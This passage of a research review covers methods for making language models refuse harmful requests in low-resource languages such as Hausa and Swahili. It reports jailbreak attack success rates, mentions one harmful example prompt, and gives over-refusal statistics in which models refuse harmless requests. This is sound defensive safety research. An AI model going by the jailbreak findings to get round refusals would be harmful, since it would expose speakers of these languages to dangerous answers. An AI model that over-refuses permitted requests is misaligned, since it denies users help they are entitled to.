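If the model fails to connect harmful Hausa requests to refusal, a small adapter could plausibly fix this. In the example, harmful Hausa requests scored 4 and harmless ones 1, with a refusal threshold of 5. The adapter only has to add 2 to the harmfulness score of any prompt in Hausa, and a prompt's language can be identified almost perfectly from a model's early layers. Harmful requests then score 6 and are refused, while harmless ones score 3 and are answered. If training adds 5 instead, the scores become 9 and 6, and the model refuses everything in Hausa. The harmless Hausa examples recommended above would also help to find the right amount to add.

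The team may not need many examples. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language were often enough to improve the threshold of a classifier based on the high-resource direction. Their full method uses 32 examples of each kind, and its classifier decides during generation whether to add or remove the direction. With this method, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was 54.5 percentage points in the six low-resource languages, against about 34 in the unmodified models. The method changes the model's internal vectors and trains no adapter, so the result is only indirect evidence for LoRA, but it suggests that the missing change is small.

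Raising refusal scores doesn't help if the model can't tell harmful Hausa requests from harmless ones. If both score 2, the model still answers both after adding 2 and refuses both after adding 5, so it has to learn more Hausa first. Some training methods try to pull Hausa and English representations together directly, but they also need reliable Hausa text.

Improving a model's Hausa won't by itself make it refuse harmful requests either. Oppong and colleagues also looked at AfriqueQwen-8B, a model with further pre-training on African languages but no safety training. The native speakers found that it understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well, but it complied with harmful requests even in English, so it had no refusal behaviour to transfer.

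Aziz and colleagues couldn't get the model to refuse some prompts at any strength, which suggests a problem closer to the output. The signal is present, but the model doesn't turn it into a refusal in that language. An adapter might fix this fairly easily, since SFT on Hausa refusals teaches the model how a refusal in Hausa begins, but nobody in these studies tried it.

Refusal rates differ widely between base models before any training. In the six low-resource languages, Gemma-2-9B refused 70.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Hausa wasn't among the six, so the team would have to run its own comparison. It could ask each candidate model to summarise a few hundred Hausa requests in English, including pairs that differ only in the harmful phrase, and have a Hausa speaker check the summaries. A model that summarises most of the requests correctly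 but still answers the harmful ones is a good candidate for an adapter.

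## Training objectives that tie languages together

Developers can train a model to refuse in Hausa using Hausa refusals, but someone has to write or translate them. Three recent methods avoid most of that work by using the model's own behaviour in English as the target. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu et al., 2026) aligns the model's internal vectors for translated requests with those for the English versions. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2025) trains the model to match, in other languages, how strongly it prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in English. The newest, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026), trains the model to imitate the answers it gives when also given the request in English.

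All three methods brought large gains in some low-resource languages. These results are better evidence about pre-training coverage than about adapters, because Bu et al. and Qin et al. trained all their models' weights, including when they reran MPO for comparison.

### Lining up translated requests

Bu and colleagues add a multilingual consistency loss to ordinary safety training in English. In their main experiments, the ordinary training is DPO on 2,835 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. GPT-4o translated the requests, but not the answers, into nine other languages. They class five of these as low-resource: Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish.

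At each training step, the model reads a request in all ten languages. The method takes the vector of the last token at the final layer, applies a small linear map that learns along with the model, and scales the result to length 1. The ten vectors become the columns of a matrix $Z$, whose singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ give the strengths of its separate directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The loss rewards this:

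$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\sigma_j/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between the singular values. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the consistency term.

A two-dimensional example with only English and Hausa shows how the loss behaves. Suppose a request has the vector $(1, 0)$ in English. If $c$ is the cosine between this vector and the Hausa one, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. With $\tau = 0.2$, a value that Bu and colleagues recommend, the loss falls as the Hausa vector turns towards the English one:

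| Hausa vector | Cosine with English | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.693 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.218 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.041 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

In the second row, dividing the singular values by $\tau$ gives 5.66 and 4.24. The fraction in the formula is then 0.80, and $-\log 0.80$ is about 0.22. Most of the loss has gone by the time the cosine reaches 0.6, so the pressure on the vectors eases long before they coincide. (A Hausa vector of $(-1, 0)$ would also have a loss near zero, since it lies on the same line. This is probably harmless, because translations of one request are unlikely to start out pointing in opposite directions.)

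Relaxing the loss seems to help. When Bu and colleagues used a strict version, with a target cosine similarity of 1 for every pair of languages, the average rate of safe answers rose from 95.9% to 98.1%, but a multilingual knowledge score fell from 52.7 to 45.9.

The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered safely on 180 requests from the same source as the training data. That data covered all five languages.

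| Language | Original model | English DPO only | DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |

English DPO alone did almost nothing for Swahili, so the added term must account for nearly all of the Swahili gain. Gemma-2-9B, which started much higher in most languages, rose from 18.9% to 95.0% in Kurdish. Javanese was the only low-resource language held out of training. It was tested on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts with translations checked by native speakers. The attack success rate against Qwen in Javanese fell from 10.2% to 0.3%, but English DPO alone lowered it to 4.1%.

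The trained model often answers in English when the request is in a low-resource language. This is expected because the last token's vector at the final layer determines the first word of the answer. If the Swahili vector resembles the English one, the answer is likely to start with an apology in English. An English answer may be good enough for safety, but a Swahili speaker who asks a harmless question probably wants an answer in Swahili.

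General ability in English hardly changed. On MMMLU-lite, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 14 other languages, Qwen's score fell from 55.2 to 52.7, while Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Bu and colleagues also applied the loss at earlier layers of Qwen. Applying it at the middle-to-late layers preserved multilingual knowledge better but improved safety less.

### Matching the preference for a safe answer

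Zhao and colleagues start from a number that anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute. For a request $x$ with a safe answer $y_w$ and an unsafe answer $y_l$, the reward gap is the difference in average log-probability per token:

$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

In English, Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 1.58, so a typical token of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe answer. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, a factor of 1.05. The model mostly gave more unsafe answers in languages with small gaps, but the relationship is loose. Chinese and Korean had similar gaps, 0.36 and 0.29, yet the model failed on 22% of the Chinese requests and 50% of the Korean ones.

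MPO trains the gap in the target language, $RG^t$, to match the gap for the same request in English, $RG^d$, which comes from a frozen copy of the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \left(\beta\,RG^t - RG^d\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 1$, a Swahili gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 give a loss of 2.34. If the Swahili gap grows to 1.00, the loss falls to 0.34, and at 1.58 it is zero. If the Swahili gap exceeds 1.58, the loss rises again and training reduces the gap. DPO has no such stopping point, so it keeps widening the gap between the two answers, though more and more weakly. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_2$, penalises any change in the model's internal vectors for the English requests.

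MPO needs answers in the target language. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and translated them into six other languages with Google Translate, for 700 pairs in all. Machine translation can blur the difference between two answers, but this affects MPO less because it takes the size of the target gap between them from the original English. MPO outperformed the other preference methods when the data was translated with each of three NLLB models, the smallest with 600 million parameters.

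The low-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili, were both in the training data. The figures below are failure rates on MultiJail, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe or irrelevant answer. Zhao and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but it is broader than ASR as defined earlier.

| Model and language | Original model | DPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
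| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bengali | 20.3% | 23.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Swahili | 14.6% | 13.3% | 7.9% |

The benefit seems to come from the English signal. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the model's own Swahili gap, Llama's failure rate in Swahili rose to 81.9%. Using the average English gap of 1.58 as the target for every request helped only a little, so the variation between requests is evidently useful.

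MPO had little effect on general ability. Llama's average over the six target languages went from 4.81 to 4.92 on MT-Bench, from 45.4% to 44.7% on a knowledge test and from 40.1% to 44.7% on school mathematics.

The evidence on held-out languages comes from researchers with a competing method. Qin and colleagues reran MPO without Swahili or Javanese in the training data. On Llama-3-8B, the failure rate fell from 69.5% to 14.9% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 22.2% in Javanese. In Bengali, which was in the training data, it rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Javanese failure rate rose from 15.6% to 31.4%. When Bu and colleagues reran MPO on the same Qwen model with more training languages, the Javanese rate fell from 10.2% to 2.9%. Transfer to held-out languages seems to depend heavily on the training data and languages.

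### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation requires harmful requests in both English and the target language, but no written answers in any language. Qin and colleagues use the same model as student and teacher. If the student receives a request in Bengali, the teacher, a frozen copy, receives that request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. With the English version and the instruction, Llama-3-8B failed on 3.8% of MultiJail prompts, averaged over ten languages, compared with 21.2% without them.

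Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The student answers the Bengali request.
2. At every token of that answer, both copies compute their probabilities for the next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In this version, which Qin and colleagues call on-policy, the student gets corrections on text it would really write, mistakes included. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer. With $x$ as the Bengali request, $x^*$ as its English version, $C$ as the instruction and $L$ as the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is

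$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^*, C, y_{<t})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities $p_S$ are from the teacher's $p_T$, and is zero if they agree.

The weight $w_t$ focuses training on the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies. It is the teacher's confidence score multiplied by one minus the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's top token. Suppose the teacher's confidence score is 0.9 for each of two tokens. If the student assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the first, which starts a refusal, the weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it assigns 0.95 to the second, a filler word, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the first token counts 18 times as much. The method then rescales the weights so that they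 average 1 over the answer. Most of the gain comes without the weighting, which lowered Llama-3-8B's average failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%.

The training requests, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, came from XSafety, a set of 2,800 professionally translated safety prompts. Swahili and Javanese, which Qin and colleagues also class as low-resource, were held out of training. The next table shows MultiJail failure rates before and after on-policy training, again counting invalid answers (nonsense or irrelevant text) as failures.

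| Model | Bengali (trained) | Swahili (held out) | Javanese (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.5% → 5.7% | 32.1% → 3.2% | 9.5% → 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.0% → 2.2% | 69.5% → 4.1% | 39.4% → 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% → 5.4% | 99.1% → 33.3% | 15.6% → 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% → 3.8% | 94.9% → 67.6% | 19.7% → 16.8% |

GPT-4o judged these answers. On a second test, Qin and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 judge the same answers. With all three judges, the average failure rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 12–16% to about 2%.

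Self-distillation preserved general ability much better than ordinary SFT. Llama-3-8B scored 48.2% on a 15-language knowledge test both before and after self-distillation, but 17.7% after SFT on refusals that GPT-4o had written for the same requests. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal, instead of the English request and the instruction, was similarly damaging. The knowledge score fell to 18.6%, and the failure rate was 11.6% instead of 2.0%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the student then learns a shortcut to the refusal rather than how to judge the request.

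One pass through the data took 2.1 hours for Llama-3-8B on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. That is within a small team's budget, but the model must already refuse well in English because, as Qin and colleagues note, a teacher with weak English safeguards may pass its failures on to the student. The method is therefore unsuitable for AfriqueQwen-8B, which has no English refusals to transfer.

### Nonsense scored as a successful attack

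The Qwen models still have alarming failure rates in Swahili, but most of those failures aren't harmful answers. For the two models after on-policy training, Qin and colleagues report how many answers were unsafe and how many invalid, from which the other columns follow:

| Model, Swahili | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid | Following rate | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 7.9% |
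| Qwen3-8B | 32.4% | 6.7% | 61.0% | 39.0% | 17.1% |

Qwen3-8B has a failure rate of 67.6%, mainly because it can barely write Swahili. It gives a harmful answer to about one prompt in fifteen.

One example in the preprint shows this. The Swahili prompt asks what to charge men for sex with the writer's adult daughter. The original Qwen3-8B reasoned in English that the question was about money for a wedding, then kept repeating the same few Swahili words. After self-distillation, the model correctly identified the request in its English reasoning and considered whether it was illegal or harmful, but its Swahili answer was still incoherent. Qin and colleagues label the original reasoning unsafe, but it looks more like a misunderstanding than a willingness to help. This is only one example, and they may have picked it because it was clear.

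There is a good case for counting nonsense as a failure, but it makes figures from different studies almost impossible to compare. Qin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, before any training, had a Swahili attack success rate of 99.1% on MultiJail. Bu and colleagues report 30.8%, probably because they counted only unsafe answers. If so, and if the two tests were otherwise alike, about 31% of the original model's answers were unsafe, 68% were nonsense and 1% were safe. With the nonsense left out, its harmful rate would have been around 97%, so the fall to 7.9% would still be a large improvement.

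A low attack success rate can be misleading if nonsense answers count as harmless. In Bu and colleagues' rerun of MPO on Qwen2.5-7B, the Swahili attack success rate on MultiJail was 0.3%, but only 4.4% of the same model's Swahili answers counted as safe on their other test. The prompts differed, but the model probably wrote nonsense nearly every time, which counts as harmless on the first test and as a failure on the second. Their own method did well on both tests, with 0.6% and 92.8%, so it was making the model refuse. Part of the reason may be that the model switched to English and so avoided writing Swahili.

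The human checks don't fully settle how much was nonsense. Qin and colleagues had five people review nearly 2,000 of GPT-4o's labels. The reviewers agreed with more than 97% of them, but they read English machine translations, which can turn broken Swahili into passable English or passable Swahili into broken English.

### Harmless requests in the same languages

The evidence is weakest on over-refusal. Bu and colleagues didn't measure it. Qin and colleagues mention tests on harmless requests, but their preprint gives no refusal rates from them. Zhao and colleagues' MT-Bench scores are some evidence that MPO doesn't cause much over-refusal, because MT-Bench consists of ordinary, open-ended questions and a model that refused them would score badly.

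The consistency loss is the most worrying of the three in this respect. It pulls translations of the same request together but doesn't push different requests apart, so a model could satisfy it by giving every Pashto prompt the vector of a harmful English one. Bu and colleagues also trained a version after damaging 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them off or inserting unrelated text. It gave safe answers 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the version trained on clean translations. They interpret this as a sign that safety is robust to poor translation, but we would also expect this result if the model had learned to refuse every prompt in Pashto.

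Their knowledge tests suggest that the model doesn't refuse everything. Its average score in the languages it had trained on, which include Bengali and Swahili, fell only from 51.2 to 48.5. Blanket refusal in those two languages should have lowered the average far more. Still, a multiple-choice exam question is very different from a request for help. A better test would use pairs of requests that differ only in the harmful phrase, like those of Ifebi and colleagues.

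### Large gains without better Swahili

These gains are substantial, and in the clearest case they came without any improvement in the model's knowledge of the language. Llama-3-8B saw no Swahili during self-distillation, and it solved 30.4% of school mathematics problems in Swahili before and 29.2% after. Its failure rate on harmful Swahili prompts still fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, so the Swahili it had picked up in pre-training was enough for it to refuse. This contradicts Lemofouet and colleagues' claim, taken as a general statement about cross-lingual transfer, and fits the view that many models understand more than their refusals suggest.

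If pre-training coverage limited the gains, models that know more Swahili should improve more. The results of Qin and colleagues don't show that pattern:

| Model | Swahili mathematics before training | Share of Swahili failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 29% |

Qwen3-8B did about as well as Llama-3-8B in mathematics but improved far less, because it couldn't write a proper answer. A mathematics test requires only a correct final number, so it is a poor measure of writing. Poor pre-training coverage apparently limits what a model can write in Swahili, even where it understands enough to refuse.

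Llama-2-7B-Chat's result is harder to explain. The model solved none of the mathematics problems and scored 27% on the knowledge test in Swahili, barely above guessing. Yet after training it responded safely to nearly 97% of harmful Swahili prompts. It may be reacting to a few alarming words, or it may refuse almost anything in Swahili. Only testing it on harmless Swahili requests could show which.

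The choice of languages also makes the results look better than they might for Hausa. Swahili has a fair amount of text online, Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, and Javanese is related to Indonesian, which models usually handle well. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B failed on only 15.6% of the Javanese prompts, less than in Bengali. These languages are only moderately low-resource, and a language such as Kamba or Twi would be a much harder test. Pashto and Kurdish come closest to such a test, and the consistency loss worked well in both. But the model had trained on both languages, the test requests came from the same source as the training data, and Bu and colleagues didn't measure the model's ability in either language.

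None of the three losses requires updating all the weights. Self-distillation suits LoRA particularly well because the frozen teacher is the model with its adapter switched off, so no second copy is needed in memory. The small adapters that were enough to make models refuse in English may therefore be enough here too, but these experiments don't test that.

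## Translated and synthetic safety data

Self-distillation and the consistency loss need harmful requests in the target language, but no written answers. Ordinary SFT needs both harmful requests and refusals. Such text is scarce outside English. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) notes that languages other than English made up only 3% of the data Meta used for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3. A team that wants Hausa safety data will probably have to write it, translate it or generate it with a model.

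Handwritten safety data is the best, but it requires native speakers willing to spend weeks on requests for poisons and scams. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that this work is slow and costly, and that human red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, rarely covers low-resource languages at scale. Most teams therefore translate English data or generate data with a model.

Deng and colleagues proposed an early automated method, Self-Defence, in the 2023 paper that introduced MultiJail. A language model writes harmful and harmless requests in English with suitable answers, then translates them, and developers fine-tune on the resulting data. However, a model that is weak in Hausa will produce poor Hausa training data.

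### What translation breaks

Shukla and colleagues (2026), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that translation often changes the meaning of harms made up of several elements, so safety systems miss them.

Translation can also change how harmful a request is. If a translation program turns a slur into the neutral name of a group, a hateful request may become an ordinary question. The training data still pairs it with a refusal, so the model learns to refuse ordinary questions about that group. This could cause over-refusal even in a model that understands the language perfectly. Lemofouet and colleagues mention a framework by Ge and colleagues (2025), designed to preserve toxicity in translation and tested on Singlish. Translation may also have blurred the difference between the paired answers used to train the reward model in the Llama 2 experiment, which performed at chance level.

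English safety datasets lack local references, and translation does not add them. For example, an English dataset is unlikely to mention the toxic products that GPT-OSS-20B recommended to Hausa speakers.

Finally, the translating model may refuse to translate harmful text. Well-aligned models are often the best translators, but they can respond to a request to translate bomb-making instructions as if it were a request for the instructions.

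### Taking the harm out before translating

Neuwinger and colleagues get around these refusals by removing the harmful words first. Suppose that a request asks where to buy an opioid without a prescription. Their pipeline, which they used to build a dataset called MSafeTemp, would treat it roughly like this:

1. A model replaces "an opioid" with a labelled slot, such as "[controlled drug]".
2. It translates the rest of the sentence, which no longer contains anything dangerous, and writes two paraphrases in the target language.
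3. It fills the slot in each of the three templates with up to five harmful entries, which gives up to 15 harmful prompts per request and language.
4. It fills the same slot with harmless entries, such as "vitamin C", to get a request that looks similar but deserves an answer.
5. Where one fits, it inserts a local person, group, place or event from a "cultural card", a list that a model has compiled for that language.

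One of their real examples begins with an English role-play in which a recruiter justifies not hiring women over 35. The translated Swiss German version targets older people in general, and the localized one targets asylum seekers.

The open model Gemma-4-31B generates all this text, and GPT-OSS-120B checks it. In early versions, GPT-OSS-120B sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict, which caused most of the rejections. Neuwinger and colleagues now ask it separate yes-or-no questions and combine the answers in code. They also dropped a grammar check that mostly raised false alarms in German and sometimes added new mistakes.

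The pipeline turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. The English prompts came from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and nearly all of them were jailbreaks. Neuwinger and colleagues set aside 500 of them, and everything derived from them, for testing. They also turned 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test, into about 216,000 prompts in 60 languages, which they used only for testing.

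Harmless versions were the hardest to produce. The checks accepted 99.5% of the translated WildGuardMix templates but only 52% of the harmless prompts made from them. They accepted 61% of the harmless HarmBench prompts, and about three quarters of those they rejected were still unsafe. In the WildGuardMix data, Yoruba and Amharic had the fewest harmless slot entries of all 44 languages, with 5,540 and 5,008 compared with 12,062 in English, although the numbers of harmful entries were similar. If the training sample kept this imbalance, the model saw fewer examples of prompts it should answer in the languages where those examples probably mattered most.

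Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated 440 of the prompts, scoring them 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They called 19% of the harmless labels wrong and were unsure about most of the rest, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful. The ratings covered Chinese and ten European languages. Nobody rated the Yoruba, Amharic or Hausa prompts, so the quality of the data is least certain in the languages where machine-written text is most likely to be poor.

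### Current open models in Hausa

The tests show how much the choice of base model matters. The table gives results for the HarmBench prompts as percentages, with separate columns for Hausa. The judge was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a safety classification model.

| Model | ASR, English | ASR, translated | ASR, localized | Over-refusal | ASR, Hausa translated | ASR, Hausa localized | Over-refusal, Hausa |
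|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 19.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 22.2 | 1.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
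| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 11.1 | 38.6 | 0.0 |

Apertus-v1.5-8B is the most striking case because its averages hide how it behaves in Hausa. Across all languages, it refuses a quarter of harmless requests on average, which makes it look overcautious. In Hausa, it refuses no harmless requests and gives harmful answers to more than a third of the localized harmful ones.

On average, localized prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against most of the models, but in Hausa they succeeded more often against seven of the eight. Prompt selection may partly explain this, since a local entity fitted only about 27% of the HarmBench templates, and those may have been the more dangerous ones. Neuwinger and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on two models in twelve languages, using the same requests and wording. Local entities hardly changed how often the models failed, but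 they changed which requests succeeded. Of the failures that occurred with only one version of a request, about 45% occurred only with the local version.

Qwen3.5-27B would be a good starting point for the Hausa team. It rarely gives harmful answers in Hausa and refuses only 1.9% of harmless requests, so it may not need a safety adapter. The team should first check that its Hausa answers make sense, because attack success rate (ASR) counts nonsense as harmless. However, Qwen refused 31.1% of harmless requests when they were wrapped in typical jailbreak wording.

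### Training on the data

Neuwinger and colleagues trained their model on about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with answers, and 1.85 million general instruction examples. They deliberately included some short, simple requests among the harmless prompts. Without these, nearly every short request in the safety data would have come with a refusal, and the model could have learned to refuse short requests.

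They fine-tuned several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 128 GPUs. They mention no adapter, and the hardware and the learning rate of 0.00001 are typical of full fine-tuning, so they almost certainly updated all the weights. A poor result in these experiments therefore can't be due to an adapter that was too small.

The DPO stage, which followed SFT, used answers generated by the fine-tuned model. Most harmful prompts gave no usable pair because the model no longer complied with them. For Apertus-8B, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs came from harmless prompts, with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal. DPO therefore mainly trained the model not to over-refuse.

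The next table shows the HarmBench results for three chat models. The column headed "Sum" adds the two error rates outside English.

| Model and stage | ASR outside English | Over-refusal outside English | Sum | Over-refusal in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 10.3% | 20.6 | 20.8% |
| after SFT | 3.0% | 13.4% | 16.4 | 10.2% |
| after SFT and DPO | 1.4% | 6.3% | 7.7 | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 4.5% | 20.4 | 6.4% |
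| after SFT | 1.7% | 14.1% | 15.8 | 6.4% |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.0% | 5.3% | 7.3 | 5.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.7% | 24.2 | 10.3% |
| after SFT | 4.3% | 28.4% | 32.7 | 10.3% |
| after SFT and DPO | 2.9% | 19.8% | 22.7 | 10.1% |

SFT sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. The whole procedure reduced the sum of the errors by almost two thirds for Apertus and Llama, but for Olmo the sum was nearly the same before and after. Olmo gave far fewer harmful answers outside English, but it also refused more harmless requests.

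The models also lost some general ability during training. After both stages, accuracy on school mathematics in English had fallen from 84.0% to 68.5% for Llama, from 63.3% to 51.4% for Apertus and from 83.0% to 76.2% for Olmo. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instruction data was partly responsible.

They also started from the base version of Apertus-8B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. After SFT, it had an ASR of 3.3% and over-refusal of 13.5%, practically the same as the chat version. This is much better than the result of Shen and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, where SFT on a base model left 70.6% of relevant answers in low-resource languages harmful. The two experiments used different models and languages, and also different data, as Shen and colleagues trained on safety data alone.

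### Why Olmo refused harmless requests outside English

Olmo's English over-refusal didn't change during SFT, while the average for other languages rose tenfold. One explanation is that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in English but not well enough in languages it barely knows. Training can then only make it more or less willing to refuse in general. This is the comprehension failure described above.

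The models' language coverage is consistent with this explanation. Apertus was designed for many languages, while Olmo is mainly an English model. But Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test the idea, and the amount of training data confounds the comparison. They trained Apertus on all 2.26 million examples and Olmo on a sample of 400,000, so Apertus also had many more chances to learn which requests were harmless.

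Llama is a better comparison because it had the same smaller sample and training set-up as Olmo. Its over-refusal outside English rose by 9.6 points during SFT, compared with 25.7 for Olmo, and DPO removed nearly all of the increase. So the smaller sample can't explain Olmo's result by itself. But Olmo started with the highest ASR outside English and may have had to change more.

Bad labels are another possible cause. If native speakers consider many of the prompts labeled harmless to be harmful, some of Olmo's refusals were correct. The labels also seem better in English, where the raters agreed with 79 of 80, than in Croatian (24 of 40) or Greek (22 of 40). But all three models were given the same prompts, and Apertus and Llama ended up refusing only about 5% to 6% of them. Unless those two models answered many requests they should have refused, bad labels can account for only a small part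 of Olmo's 19.8% refusal rate.

The judge could be at fault too. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-judge 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level:

| Prompts and second judge | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Llama Guard 4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
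| Harmful, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Harmless, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The judges largely agreed about refusals but often disagreed about which answers were harmful, especially outside English, mostly because the original judge was stricter. The over-refusal figures are therefore more reliable than the ASR figures, at least for these two models. However, most of the extra over-refusal after SFT consisted of partial or hedged refusals, and a helpful answer with an unnecessary warning is much better for the user than no answer. Olmo wasn't part of this check, so it is unclear how much of its 28.4% consists of outright refusals.

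Over-refusal also affects languages the model handles well. On OR-Bench, an English test of harmless requests that sound risky, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 35.7% after SFT and were still at 24.8% after DPO. The judge rated about a fifth of those requests harmful, but that can't explain the whole increase. MSafeTemp's harmless test prompts are built the same way as its harmless training prompts, so they probably understate over-refusal on requests from real users.

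The coverage explanation would be fairly easy to test because the training data for Olmo and Apertus is public. Anyone with enough computing power could count the text in each language and check whether over-refusal after SFT is higher in languages with less text. A strong relationship within each model would be much better evidence than comparing the two models' averages.

### Five African languages

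Neuwinger and colleagues held 16 of their 60 test languages, including Hausa, out of training. After SFT and DPO, the average attack success rate on translated prompts in these 16 languages fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. In the 43 trained languages other than English, it fell to 1.1% for Apertus and 2.0% for Llama. They conclude that the training teaches refusal that transfers to new languages.

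That is true of most of the 16, but many of them have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, Galician to Portuguese, and spoken Urdu to Hindi. Neuwinger and colleagues don't group the held-out languages by resource level, but their per-language results allow a rough comparison within Africa. The figures are ASR on translated prompts before and after both training stages.

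| Language | In the training data | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

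Training removed at least 90% of Apertus's harmful answers in the three trained languages but only 38% in Hausa and 22% in Zulu. Without these two, its average for the held-out languages would be 1.4% instead of 2.3%, so they account for most of the gap between held-out and trained languages. Data in the language itself therefore seems to have made a large difference for Apertus. However, its ASR on the localized Hausa prompts fell from 17.0% to 0.0% even though Hausa was held out. The pattern is weaker for Llama, which ended at 3.6% in both Hausa and Amharic.

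The Yoruba result is hard to reconcile with the claim that synthetic data brings only marginal gains for African languages. Apertus gave a harmful answer to more than a quarter of the Yoruba prompts before training and to about one in eighty afterwards. This drop is a real improvement only if over-refusal in Yoruba is also low, and an average over dozens of languages could easily hide a bad result in one of them.

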